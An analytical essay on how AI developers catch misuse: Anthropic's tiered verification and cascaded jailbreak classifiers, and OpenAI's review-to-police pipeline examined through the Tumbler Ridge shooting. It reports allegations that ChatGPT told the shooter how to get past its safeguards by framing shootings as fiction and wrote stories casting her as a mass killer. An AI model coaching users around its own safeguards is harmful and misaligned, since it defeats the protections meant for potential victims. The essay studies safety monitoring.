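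Since October 2026, the programme has had three levels of access instead of one, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. They cover Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and later models. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation that applies for Specialized Access. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is slow for someone whose network is under attack.

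By default, verified users must agree to human review of whatever the automated systems flag. The programme therefore moves some requests from a tier where software blocks them to one where a reviewer may read them later. This suits legitimate users, but it adds to reviewers' work, and a harmful reply may already have gone out before anyone reviews the request. Some organisations have exemptions that let them use the programme without Anthropic keeping their data.

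Verification has its own errors. Someone who steals a verified user's login also gets the lighter blocking, so Anthropic has given Defense Access users until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant login checks. An honest independent tester who needs Red Team Access can't get it. Approved users still run into blocks when a task falls outside their tier.

### A cheap classifier in front of an expensive one

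A developer can also reduce false positives with a cascade, in which a second classifier checks the first one's alerts. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, describes a cascade meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from written rules, such as one that allows college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of the most restricted chemicals. The classifiers blocked about 95% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked, but they increased compute use by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

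The new system, Constitutional Classifiers++, first checks every exchange with a linear probe. It sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage, which combines the probe with a classifier that reads the user's question and Claude's answer together. During a month of live traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computing required.

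Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The first figure counts only the extra refusals that the old classifiers caused. If the second figure also includes refusals that Claude would have made without any classifier, the true improvement is larger.

These invented figures show how a cascade can achieve such a low rate:

| Stage | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
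|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| The probe sends on | 98 | 40,000 |
| The second stage blocks | 93 | 500 |

The probe wrongly flags 4% of harmless exchanges, which would be far too many to refuse. But users never notice most of these mistakes, because the second stage clears all but 500 of every 40,000 wrongly flagged exchanges. The second stage also adds little compute, because it runs on so few exchanges. If it used 24% as much compute as Claude itself, roughly what the old system used, running it on 4% of exchanges would add about 1%.

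The cascade cannot recover the two harmful exchanges that the probe missed. Its recall is the probe's recall multiplied by the second stage's recall on what it receives, 98% × 95%, or about 93%. Adding another stage at the end could only reduce this. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts to get past the real system. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure recall on real misuse, because the testers' attempts weren't a sample of what users do.

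An error rate that works well for refusals could still overwhelm a review team. In the invented example, 500 of the 593 blocks are mistakes. If a person spent ten minutes on each block, the team would need about 99 hours of reviewer time a day.

### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's procedure for violence is also a kind of cascade, but people run most of its stages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes four steps:

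1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation. They include classifiers, language models that reason about the text, blocklists and tools that match files against known material.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. She can dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or escalate it.
3. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, it gets a deeper investigation, which rates the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
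4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

The post gives no figures for how many cases reach each step, how long they wait or how often the decisions are wrong. But OpenAI has published a measure of precision for each category of harm for its moderation service. This difference is partly because software is easier to test than reviewers are, though OpenAI could count the cases at each step without any test.

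OpenAI has since added milder responses that come before a ban. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Ending chats and pausing accounts are less severe ways to treat a user whose intent is unclear, but the would-be novelist could easily trigger both by working on his stadium scene every evening.

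ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. Anthropic's verification programme takes the opposite approach. OpenAI does not have to decide who is telling the truth, but historians and novelists will also get less detail.

### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence and that OpenAI staff debated whether to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) cites this report via TechCrunch.

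OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). After the automated flag, people reviewed the account to decide whether it had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it to the police because the company had not found "credible and imminent planning".

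On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. Once her name was public, it discovered that she had used a second account and shared that with them too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to her first account.

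### The step between a ban and a referral

The classifier flagged the first account, and reviewers took the case seriously enough for OpenAI to ban the user. The dispute is about whether OpenAI should also have referred the case, a decision that people make. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems. That might help with other users, but a lower classifier threshold wouldn't have changed the June 2025 decision, because the case was already in front of reviewers.

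British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. The province's central allegation is that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral to the RCMP, Canada's national police, and that company leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province argues in its complaint that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". In a brief statement, OpenAI expressed sympathy and a commitment to work with governments and police, but it did not respond to the allegation about its leaders, which no court has tested.

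O'Leary's letter doesn't settle the matter, because it describes what "we" found without separating the reviewers from their managers. If the province is right, the reviewers had in effect put the case in the top tier and someone above them overrode it. Looser criteria alone then wouldn't be enough. OpenAI would also need a rule about who can reject a referral, perhaps one that requires a written reason and a second opinion from someone outside the chain of command. If the reviewers and their managers all agreed that the case didn't meet the criteria, the criteria were the problem.

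The parents of a critically wounded girl go further, alleging that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass attack, according to Fortune (2026). OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers a later group of cases and quotes Jason Kwon of OpenAI, who said that the company's safety staff know they may have to make a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives". Research on alert fatigue offers little on how this kind of pressure affects judgement.

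Outsiders can't yet check whether the June 2025 conversations met OpenAI's test. In December 2026 a judge refused to keep the shooter's chats entirely sealed and ordered the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints publicly with narrow redactions. The two sides still had to negotiate over the complete logs.

### "Credible and imminent"

The test covers how likely the violence is ("credible") and how soon it will happen ("imminent"). It leaves out how severe the violence would be, although a small chance of a mass shooting can justify a stronger response than a large chance of a fist fight.

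The imminence requirement is harder to defend in this case. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. If Van Rootselaar had no date in mind in June, a reviewer who applied the test perfectly would still have decided against a referral. Imminence is useful for deciding whether to call the police tonight or next week, but requiring it for any referral excludes people whose plans are still months away.

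There are good reasons for a strict test for police referrals, though. Many people write about violence because they are angry, frightened or working on a story, and a referral reveals their private conversations. Details such as a target, a weapon and a date can help separate a plan from a fantasy.

But these details are unreliable signs of a planned attack. The would-be novelist named a target and a means without planning anything, and a real attacker may never tell a chatbot where or when. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible for this reason, so that a user can qualify for referral without discussing the target, means and timing. She added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria.

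OpenAI had started refining the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter. O'Leary didn't mention any search of cases OpenAI had already closed. If the looser criteria were in force before February, such a search could have brought this case back to reviewers' attention while there was still time to act. Any company that loosens a referral rule should reread the closed cases that narrowly missed the old threshold. A one-time review of 300 cases at 40 minutes each would take 200 hours.

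### The second account

A ban stops a user from getting more help through one account, but it also stops the company from seeing what the user does there next. OpenAI therefore had a reason to decide whether to refer her case when it banned her, because it might not see more evidence later. Its system for detecting banned users who return missed her second account, and the company has promised to improve that system.

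The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026) describes a complaint by the husband of the educational assistant who died. He alleges that, in the months before the attack, Van Rootselaar repeatedly had ChatGPT write stories in which she committed gun violence, including a mass shooting in a mall. The magazine Mother Jones had earlier reported that ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

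A reviewer who saw these stories would have had the same question as with the would-be novelist, and the fictional frame would have been a bad reason to close the alert. One difference is that these stories cast the user herself as the killer. That may be a useful warning sign, but some harmless people also write violent stories about themselves, and nobody has published how often.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI, defending ChatGPT's behaviour, told the court that the chatbot refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT often resisted her. They are less helpful as a defence of the company's monitoring, because each refusal was also a signal. Some refusals may have had nothing to do with violence, but if even one in ten concerned it, OpenAI had about 180 relevant signals to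 add up.

OpenAI also told the court that she complained about newer versions of ChatGPT, said she would use another company's model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. Reviewers cannot tell from alert counts alone whether a user has left for a competitor or lost interest in violence. No single developer can see all of a user's conversations if she divides them among several companies' chatbots.

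OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. In December it argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police, because it lacks the "special duty" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. If the courts agree, companies will remain free to choose their own criteria for contacting the police; otherwise, they may refer many more doubtful cases to protect themselves, as some security analysts do.

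### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. OpenAI also didn't say which countries' police received them or how many led to arrests or charges.

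The number of users would be the least informative of these denominators. O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users, so even if there were only 200 million, OpenAI referred about one in a million that quarter. The number of investigations would be more useful. If OpenAI investigated 250 cases, it referred 80% of them, and the main decision was the reviewer's earlier choice to escalate. If it investigated 20,000, it referred only 1%, and referral depended almost entirely on how the investigators applied the criteria.

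OpenAI does publish exact counts for other matters. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation and 28 emergency government requests for user data. The company plans to issue a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including any particular figures on violence.

Even complete counts would leave the precision of referrals uncertain. If the police intervene and no attack follows, the user may have been dangerous or may never have intended violence. OpenAI could still report how often the police found a weapon or other preparations, how often they laid charges, and how often they closed the case after one visit.

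OpenAI claims that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Rijo's account of the Brazilian case comes from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC. Police accused the farmer of using ChatGPT for about two months to discuss killing his son, who is eight, and attacking officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

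The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He denies the accusation through his lawyer, and a court case can take much longer than 54 days to establish guilt. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, he lost nearly two months of freedom and contact with his son because of what he typed to a chatbot.

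The dates also don't fit the claim well. Counting back 54 days from 13 August puts the arrest around 20 June, so the referral must have come before the quarter in which OpenAI counted more than 200.

The farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, who are supposed to read the whole exchange. A question about a weapon can look different if the chatbot has just suggested a plot twist for a story. A company that refers a user to the police should send the chatbot's replies too, even though this reveals more of the conversation.

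### Judging the decision by its outcome

The Tumbler Ridge case became public because of the violence that followed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and the right decision depends on that number.

Suppose that missing a mass attack does 1,000,000 units of harm, as in the earlier example, and that a referral prevents the attack half the time. If a mistaken referral does 5,000 units of harm, mostly to the person reported, a referral is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is at least 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 500,000), or about 1%. The shooting is consistent with either one in 50 or one in 1,000 users with conversations like Van Rootselaar's going on to attack. At one in 50, OpenAI should have referred all of them. At one in 1,000, it should have referred none of them on that evidence alone,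 and the rule against referring her would have been defensible despite the terrible result.

The case also can't establish that a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received a report about a teenager's conversations and had to judge for themselves how dangerous she was. The province's claim that a call "could have prevented" the shooting is plausible, but it can't be checked because no one knows what the police would have done.

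The same problem affects O'Leary's assurance that the new criteria would catch the June 2025 account, because it is easy to write a rule that catches one known attacker. Developers avoid this mistake with classifiers by testing them on examples they didn't use in training, and OpenAI could test its referral criteria similarly. It could take a few hundred closed cases from 2025, ask reviewers to judge each one under both the old and the new criteria, and count the extra referrals. Investigators could then look for public evidence of what some of those users did afterwards. OpenAI would have to leave out Van Rootselaar's case, since every reviewer would recognise it.
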